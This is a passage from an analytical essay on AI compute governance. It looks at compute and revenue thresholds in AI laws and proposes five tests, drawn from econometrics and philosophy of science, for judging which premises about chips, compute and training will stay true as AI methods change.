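A lower threshold also covers more models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 public models, from 12 developers, above 10²⁵ FLOP. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure could range from 10 to 80, depending on investment and on how many developers stay near the frontier. Epoch AI inferred that regulators would have to handle a great many models or keep raising the threshold.

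The compute threshold has to rise to keep the list of covered models short, but it has to fall to keep covering a particular dangerous capability. No fixed threshold can do both, and regulators who adjust it have to favor one aim over the other. If the threshold rose with the frontier, it would stop covering a model that had worried officials two years earlier, even though the model would be no safer and many more developers could build it.

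The projections may be too high, because they rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute, and McCandlish says that people tend to overestimate Anthropic's. But they count each new pretraining run only once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from it, appear as one model. The count would be higher under a law that treated them separately.

This bears on quantifiability, one of the four properties that had made compute attractive. Developers can still easily add up the operations used to train a model, provided that the rules specify what to include. California's law closes one gap by counting later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original run. Outsiders find it harder to estimate training compute than they did when developers published parameter counts and dataset sizes, because frontier companies now treat it as a trade secret. McCandlish acknowledged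 that even his one-line disclosure would bring a competitive disadvantage.

### Revenue as a second test

American states kept the compute threshold but added a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models.

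The revenue test depends on a different premise, that whoever builds the most capable AI either sells a lot or belongs to a company that does. The frontier developers whose compute Epoch AI tracks fit this premise, since all are large businesses or parts of one. The premise also depends less on how models are trained. A company needs billions of dollars for research whether the next improvement comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, so revenue should remain a fair guide to who is at the frontier as long as frontier development stays expensive. Revenue is easier to audit than FLOP because companies already have to report their sales to investors or tax authorities.

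A test based on revenue also misses laboratories that have rich investors but nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product. Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply with a rule, and roughly which have the means to build something dangerous, but officials cannot use it to decide which of a company's models to examine.

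In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models, and suggested that a company's spending on AI research and development could trigger regulation. This trigger would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales. It is also closer to what now drives progress than the compute used in one training run, because it includes experiments. But companies have some freedom in what they label as AI research, especially those like Google or Meta that use similar technology throughout their businesses.

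In California's and New York's laws, the revenue test does not make up for the weakness of the compute threshold. A developer must meet both tests before the full set of duties applies, so the revenue test can only reduce the number of developers subject to them. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall outside the definition of a frontier model however much money Anthropic made. The revenue test would be more useful if lawmakers also lowered the compute threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on its own would reach many smaller companies, but combined with a $500 million revenue test it would cover more of the largest developers' models and still exempt startups and universities.

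## How to tell a structural premise from one tied to a passing regime

In February 2024, the claim that training compute indicates what a model can do seemed about as safe as the claim that only ASML sells EUV machines. Within a year, reasoning models had made training compute an unreliable guide to capability, while ASML is still the only seller. Both claims had years of consistent evidence behind them, so studying that evidence for longer would not have shown which one would soon stop being true.

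A technical regime is a period in which AI progress comes mainly from one recipe, such as ever larger pretraining runs. A premise is structural if its cause survives a change of regime, and regime-tied if it holds only while one regime lasts.

Haavelmo (1944) addressed this problem in economics in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*. He imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each throttle position. The record would be accurate enough to drive by, but it wouldn't show how the engine works, and it could become useless if any working part changed. The laws of thermodynamics and friction, which describe parts of the car, hold whatever happens to the rest. Borrowing a term from the economist Ragnar Frisch, Haavelmo said that such laws have a high degree of autonomy and that the throttle record has very little.

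He called the search for autonomous relations an art, and no formula will separate structural AI premises from temporary ones either. Five tests help: the premise's cause, invariance and generality, how long it would take to replace whatever supports it, and its reflexivity, meaning whether acting on the premise weakens it.

### Cause

A premise passes the cause test if physics, capital or long-accumulated know-how keeps it true, and fails if it depends on one way of training models. The claim that large data centers are hard to hide passes the test, because chips give off heat whatever program they run.

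The claim that training compute ranks models by capability no longer holds. It worked until about 2024 because leading developers used similar methods and differed mainly in scale. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much it contributed to the variation in a particular dataset. Letting a model work on a problem for longer always had a large potential influence on its answers, but it had little factual influence on the rankings before September 2024 because the leading models all answered almost immediately. Haavelmo warned that when data look simpler than theory suggests, researchers tend to discard the factors that would explain a later break.

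This test is hard to apply because an analyst has to know the cause, and many premises have several. "Know-how" is also an awkward category. A training recipe is know-how too, but it can spread in a few pages of text, whereas ASML's engineers could not write down much of what they know.

### Invariance

The philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalization invariant if it would continue to hold under a certain range of changes. One of his examples is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes. This would stay true if Mars moved or China changed its leader, but adding a penny to the pocket would make it false. Even an accidental truth survives most changes, so a claim's survival tells us little unless some of the changes could have made it false. A premise about AI may have held through elections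 and recessions without being tested by a change in how AI is built.

Leading-edge chipmaking passes this test. Chips for reinforcement learning need the same kind of factory as chips for pretraining, and the move to reasoning models did not make those factories easier to build. Using training compute to rank models fails the test, because that move changed how much capability a given amount of training compute represents.

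For Haavelmo, a relation is more autonomous when it holds in a larger share of the structures an economy might plausibly have. AI might next advance through larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning, more compute at inference, training spread across many sites, far more efficient algorithms, or small models specialized for one task. In all six cases, only a few factories could make advanced chips. Training compute would still rank models well in perhaps two of them, larger pretraining runs and training across many sites.

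The same approach explains why a legal threshold is more fragile than the science behind it. Haavelmo called a relation confluent if it combines several others, and noted that it can't be more autonomous than the least autonomous of them. A rule that singles out models above 10²⁶ operations assumes that compute lowers prediction error, that lower error brings capability, and that capability brings danger. If each link had an independent 80% chance of surviving five years, the chance of all three surviving would be about 51%.

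In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, a point now known as the Lucas critique. For example, past data had suggested that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but the pattern disappeared once people came to expect inflation and changed their behavior. Nearly all the data linking compute to capability came from years when no law depended on a developer's FLOP count. Developers now have a reason to keep training runs small to avoid a legal threshold, though nothing public suggests that they have done so.

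A threshold used to cap training compute could reduce capability by less than the correlation between the two suggests, even if nobody tried to evade it. Woodward describes a barometer that falls before storms because air pressure drives both, so moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. Unlike the barometer reading, training compute does have a causal effect, because it improves models, but part of its correlation with capability may come from rich developers having both larger runs and better methods.

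The invariance test can fail if its list of possible changes is incomplete. Someone who doesn't foresee the next regime can mistake a premise tied to the current one for a structural premise. A list drawn up in 2020, for example, could easily have omitted reasoning models.

### Generality

Philosophers have traditionally required that scientific laws not name particular people, places or things. Similarly, a structural premise should refer to a role, such as "very few suppliers", rather than to whichever company fills it at the time.

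Hwang provides an example of each. He described Nvidia and Xilinx as the market leaders whose chips would support machine learning. Xilinx had 53% of the 2016 market for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that customers can reconfigure after purchase, and the industry was discussing FPGAs as a possible successor to the GPU. FPGAs never became a main platform for AI, and Xilinx is now part of AMD. Hwang's more general claim, that a few American firms design the important chips and depend on factories in Taiwan to make them, has held up much better.

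The more general a premise is, the less it guides policy. An official handling export licenses needs to know which companies are involved, and "very few suppliers" doesn't name them. A premise can also be so general that no evidence could refute it, as with "more compute helps". The best compromise is to state the role in general terms and name whoever fills it as a dated example, so that only the example goes out of date.

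Woodward raises a stronger objection by rejecting the traditional requirement that an explanatory generalization not refer to particular things, times or places. He argues that a generalization can be invariant even if it holds only for a limited time or place. The claim that ASML is the only seller of EUV machines names a company, yet it has outlasted many claims that named nobody. A premise that contains a name is still suspect, but the reason the named party holds its position matters more than the name itself.

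### Replacement time

Premises last longer when whatever supports them takes longer to replace.

| What someone would have to replace | Evidence on the time needed |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Multiple decades and billions of dollars the first time |
| A maker of high-bandwidth memory | About ten years for CXMT to reach small-scale production |
| A leading-edge factory | About four and a half years from announcement to volume production for TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona |
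| A very large AI data center | About two years in the United States |
| A training method | Four months from OpenAI's first reasoning model to DeepSeek's R1 |

The figure for EUV comes from Sastry and colleagues, and the one for reasoning models from Rhodium Group. EUV lithography easily meets the five-year threshold used for chokepoints, but a training method does not. An ordinary leading-edge factory comes close to the threshold, but the Arizona plant belongs to a company that already knew how to run one. A newcomer would also need years to raise its yields.

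Some policies need a premise to hold for more than five years. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters inside AI chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and install widely. If work had begun when Ansari published in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. The premise that a few firms make the chips has to hold at least until then, and Ansari warns that chipmaking may stay concentrated enough for only about that long.

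Historical development times can mislead in two ways. A follower knows the technology is possible, so it may need much less time than the pioneer did. A rival may also find a way around the missing part. Rhodium Group points out that TSMC and Samsung both made 7-nanometer chips in volume with older lithography before they switched to EUV. SMIC has since made them the same way. The time that matters is how long a rival needs to do the job another way, which is harder to estimate than how long it needs to copy a machine.

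### Reflexivity

Some premises weaken because people act on them. The concentration premise passes this test, since a rule that makes cloud companies report their largest customers does not create new cloud companies. Export controls are the standard example of a policy that weakens its own premise. Sastry and colleagues expected that buyers cut off from the best chips would try to use more of the worse ones, and that China would have more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. Hwang warned in 2018 of a subtler reaction, research into methods that need less hardware.

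Nearly every premise that gives a government power over somebody fails this test, since people with something to lose will look for ways to escape that power. The important difference is how much a policy adds to existing incentives. Sastry and colleagues granted that scrutiny of large training runs could encourage more efficient algorithms, but noted that developers already have a strong incentive to find them, because better algorithms let them do more with the compute they have. The export controls, by contrast, gave Chinese chip factories a strong new reason to buy domestic tools.

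Reactions can also have the opposite effect. By holding back imports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing made AI chips scarcer in China than Washington was then trying to make them.

### The tests applied to the original claims

The table applies the five tests to eight claims, using only information available when each was made. The May 2018 claims come from OpenAI, the April 2020 claim from Khan and Mann, and the February 2024 claims from Sastry and colleagues. A claim that passes at least four tests counts as structural, which is a prediction that it would still be true as worded in December 2026.

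| Claim, close to its original wording | Cause | Invariance | Generality | Replacement time | Reflexivity | Predicted to last? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018: compute in the largest runs doubles every 3.4 months | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | No | Held in a weaker form |
| May 2018: more compute leads predictably to better performance | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | No | Held in a weaker form |
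| April 2020: computing power for AI becomes "increasingly expensive" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | No | Held |
| February 2024: large AI data centers belong mostly to "a few large cloud providers" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Yes | Held |
| February 2024: EUV lithography and fabrication have "a small number of actors" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Yes | Held |
| February 2024: outsiders can detect large-scale AI, which takes thousands of chips in a large data center | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | No | Held for single large sites, otherwise undecided |
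| February 2024: it is possible "to exclude users from accessing AI chips" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Yes | Held in a weaker form |
| February 2024: compute is among "the most reliable indicators" of a system's potential impact | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | No | Held for a time |

Some of these scores are debatable. The 2018 claim that compute improves performance passes on invariance because OpenAI's data covered image classifiers, translation systems and game-playing programs, but it fails on cause because the evidence was a pattern within deep learning that nobody could fully explain. The detection premise fails on invariance because Sastry and colleagues already knew developers might learn to train across many sites.

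Leaving out detection, where the verdict is partly open, the predictions were right for five claims and wrong for two.

The premise of rising cost held up better than predicted. In 2020 the obvious cause was the growth of training runs, so the trend seemed to depend on a single recipe. But when growth in pretraining paused, developers spent the money on other kinds of research because they were still trying to outdo each other. An analyst who had applied John Sutton's 1991 theory of sunk costs could have identified rivalry as the cause and passed the claim on cause and invariance, giving it a score of four. The result depended on how well the analyst understood the industry, which is a weakness in a test meant to replace hindsight.

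Excludability gave governments less control than predicted. Chips are still physical objects, and whoever holds one can still refuse to share it, but smuggling, cloud rentals and policy changes in Washington all made that power less useful. The five tests help judge how long a premise will last, but they don't measure how much control it provides in the meantime.

The tests also overlap. Cause and invariance gave the same answer for six of the eight claims, and generality added little, since only the doubling time failed it. A much cruder rule, that claims about hardware last and claims about training do not, gets the same five right and the same two wrong. On this record, the five tests are more useful for explaining a verdict than for predicting one. The two approaches disagree only about detection. The crude rule implies that large-scale AI will remain visible, while the five tests suggest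 that training will eventually spread across sites too small to notice.

### Can compute replace data?

In 2018 Hwang argued that computing power could substitute for data in "certain domains" through self-play and simulation learning. In simulation learning, for example, a robot arm practices on virtual objects, which costs far less than a warehouse full of real ones. He also described a related technique, meta-learning, in which a computer searches for better network designs, so that compute makes up for a shortage of experts and replaces some of the data.

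The claim looked right in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaZero had just reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi without training on human games, which its predecessors had needed.

By 2022 the idea that compute could replace human data and expertise looked irrelevant, because language models had become the center of the field and needed enormous amounts of human writing. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for DeepMind that year shows that compute was a poor substitute for text. With their constants, the part of Chinchilla's loss that more parameters and data could remove is about 0.25. For an infinitely large model trained on a tenth as much text, that part would still be about 0.31, because the data term, B/D^β, does not depend on the number of parameters. Automated search had not replaced experts either. People designed the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language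 models, and Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

By 2025 the claim looked right again. Developers train reasoning models on the models' own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. They also use models to write training text. Good human data still matters, though. In Patel and Han's experiments, better datasets reduced the compute needed, so data substituted for compute as well.

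Hwang's claim, as he worded it, was true in all three years. It held for a structural reason, which is that compute can replace data wherever a computer can easily produce examples and judge the results. Hwang came close to saying this when he warned that simulation works only if it is realistic enough, and would be harder for social behavior or ecosystems than for robots. The claim's importance, however, is tied to the regime, because it depends on how much AI progress takes place in the domains where the claim applies, and that amount changed.

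He deserves partial credit because he was right about the mechanism, but the domains he picked out were robotics, financial markets, online advertising and military drones, and the technique has so far mattered most in mathematics and code. Someone judging the claim could also make it look wrong by choosing 2022 or right by choosing 2025. The only way to prevent this is to fix the scoring date in advance or report how the claim fared in every year.

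### Frontier capability for a thousandth of the compute

If someone found a method that matched the best models with a thousandth of the training compute, training an equivalent of Grok 4 would take 5 × 10²³ FLOP, not much more than GPT-3 took, and cost about half a million dollars. A hundred H100s could train it in 102 days, drawing around 140 kilowatts.

Compute would immediately stop being a useful measure of capability. The model's training compute would be one-twentieth of the European Union's threshold and one two-hundredth of California's. Lowering the thresholds a thousandfold would not help much, because they would then cover many older and weaker models.

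Detection and denial would fail next, as soon as other people learned the method. If it spread as fast as reasoning models did, that would take a few months. No satellite would pick out a site that draws 140 kilowatts, and export controls on new chips would not affect chips already sold. China's estimated 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would be enough for 19,000 such training runs at once. If the inventor kept the method secret, though, that one developer would at first have a thousandfold advantage, and capability would be more concentrated than ever.

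The cost of frontier training would depend on whether the new method kept improving with scale. If it did, developers with 100,000 chips would use all of them, and frontier training would again be too expensive for smaller developers. In early 2025, Rhodium Group argued that developers would respond to DeepSeek's efficient models this way, building more powerful systems rather than cutting their compute budgets. If the method stopped improving, developers would have little reason to pay for larger runs, and the premise that frontier training is expensive could stop holding within one or two generations of models.

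The number of frontier developers would probably rise much sooner than the number of large chip owners, because the hyperscalers would still have their buildings and many of their contracts run for five years. How long they stayed dominant would depend on inference. If running the new models also became a thousand times cheaper, customers would have to use them about a thousand times as much to keep the same chips busy.

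The chokepoints would remain, since a better algorithm does not help anyone build an EUV machine. But they would stop mattering for frontier training early on, at about the time denial failed. A premise can be structural and still become irrelevant, because its usefulness to policy depends on other premises that may not be.

A thousandfold gain in one step is extreme. It would take almost 11 years at the 1.9-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured, and seven or eight at the faster rate once measured in image recognition. Something like the thought experiment may therefore be happening slowly, though budgets are rising at the same time. The record so far fits the predicted order, since the use of compute as a measure has been the first premise to fail.

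### How far eight years of evidence can go

Five correct predictions out of seven is weak support for the tests, because coin flips would do at least as well about 23% of the time. The claims are also not independent, since five of the eight come from one paper and all eight concern one industry. The five from that paper were less than three years old in December 2026, which is too little time to judge a premise that rests on a decade of accumulated skill.

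Hindsight weakens the evidence further. Anyone choosing tests in 2026 already knows that FLOP thresholds ran into trouble and that ASML kept its monopoly, and will naturally prefer questions that separate the two. Ten plausible tests yield 252 possible sets of five, and some of those sets will fit seven outcomes well by luck. Scoring each claim on what people knew at the time removes some of this bias, but not the bias in choosing the tests.

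Successful claims are also easier to remember. People still cite Hwang for seeing that hardware is concentrated and governable, but hardly anyone recalls his worry that companies would wire models permanently into chips, making biased or vulnerable models hard to repair. Nearly all important models still run as software that developers can update. A fairer study would score every testable claim in a few early papers, including the dull ones.

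The most serious objection to calling these premises structural is that deep learning has lasted through the whole period. The premises may have survived because developers kept building AI out of large neural networks trained on parallel chips. Reasoning models changed where the compute goes, but they needed just as much of it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged something similar in a footnote, writing that their focus on deep learning, which uses far more compute than older techniques such as classical planning, "admittedly biases our analysis" toward the conclusion that compute matters.

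The objection follows the logic of Haavelmo's earlier distinction between a relation's autonomy, which concerns all the changes it could withstand, and its persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur. A fragile relation can last for decades if nothing disturbs it, so a premise's survival since 2018 is direct evidence only of persistence.

The premises about rising cost, the value of scale and the concentration of AI data centers all depend on AI's need for large amounts of compute. They have never been tested against a rival to deep learning, so any claim that they would survive one rests on argument, not on the record. The premise about chokepoints depends less on how AI is built. ASML's monopoly and TSMC's lead come from the difficulty of making any advanced chip, including the ones in phones, and engineers can study that difficulty without knowing how anyone will build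 AI in 2035. If deep learning gave way to something that ran well on ordinary computers, EUV machines would be just as hard to make, but a government could no longer learn much about AI from them.
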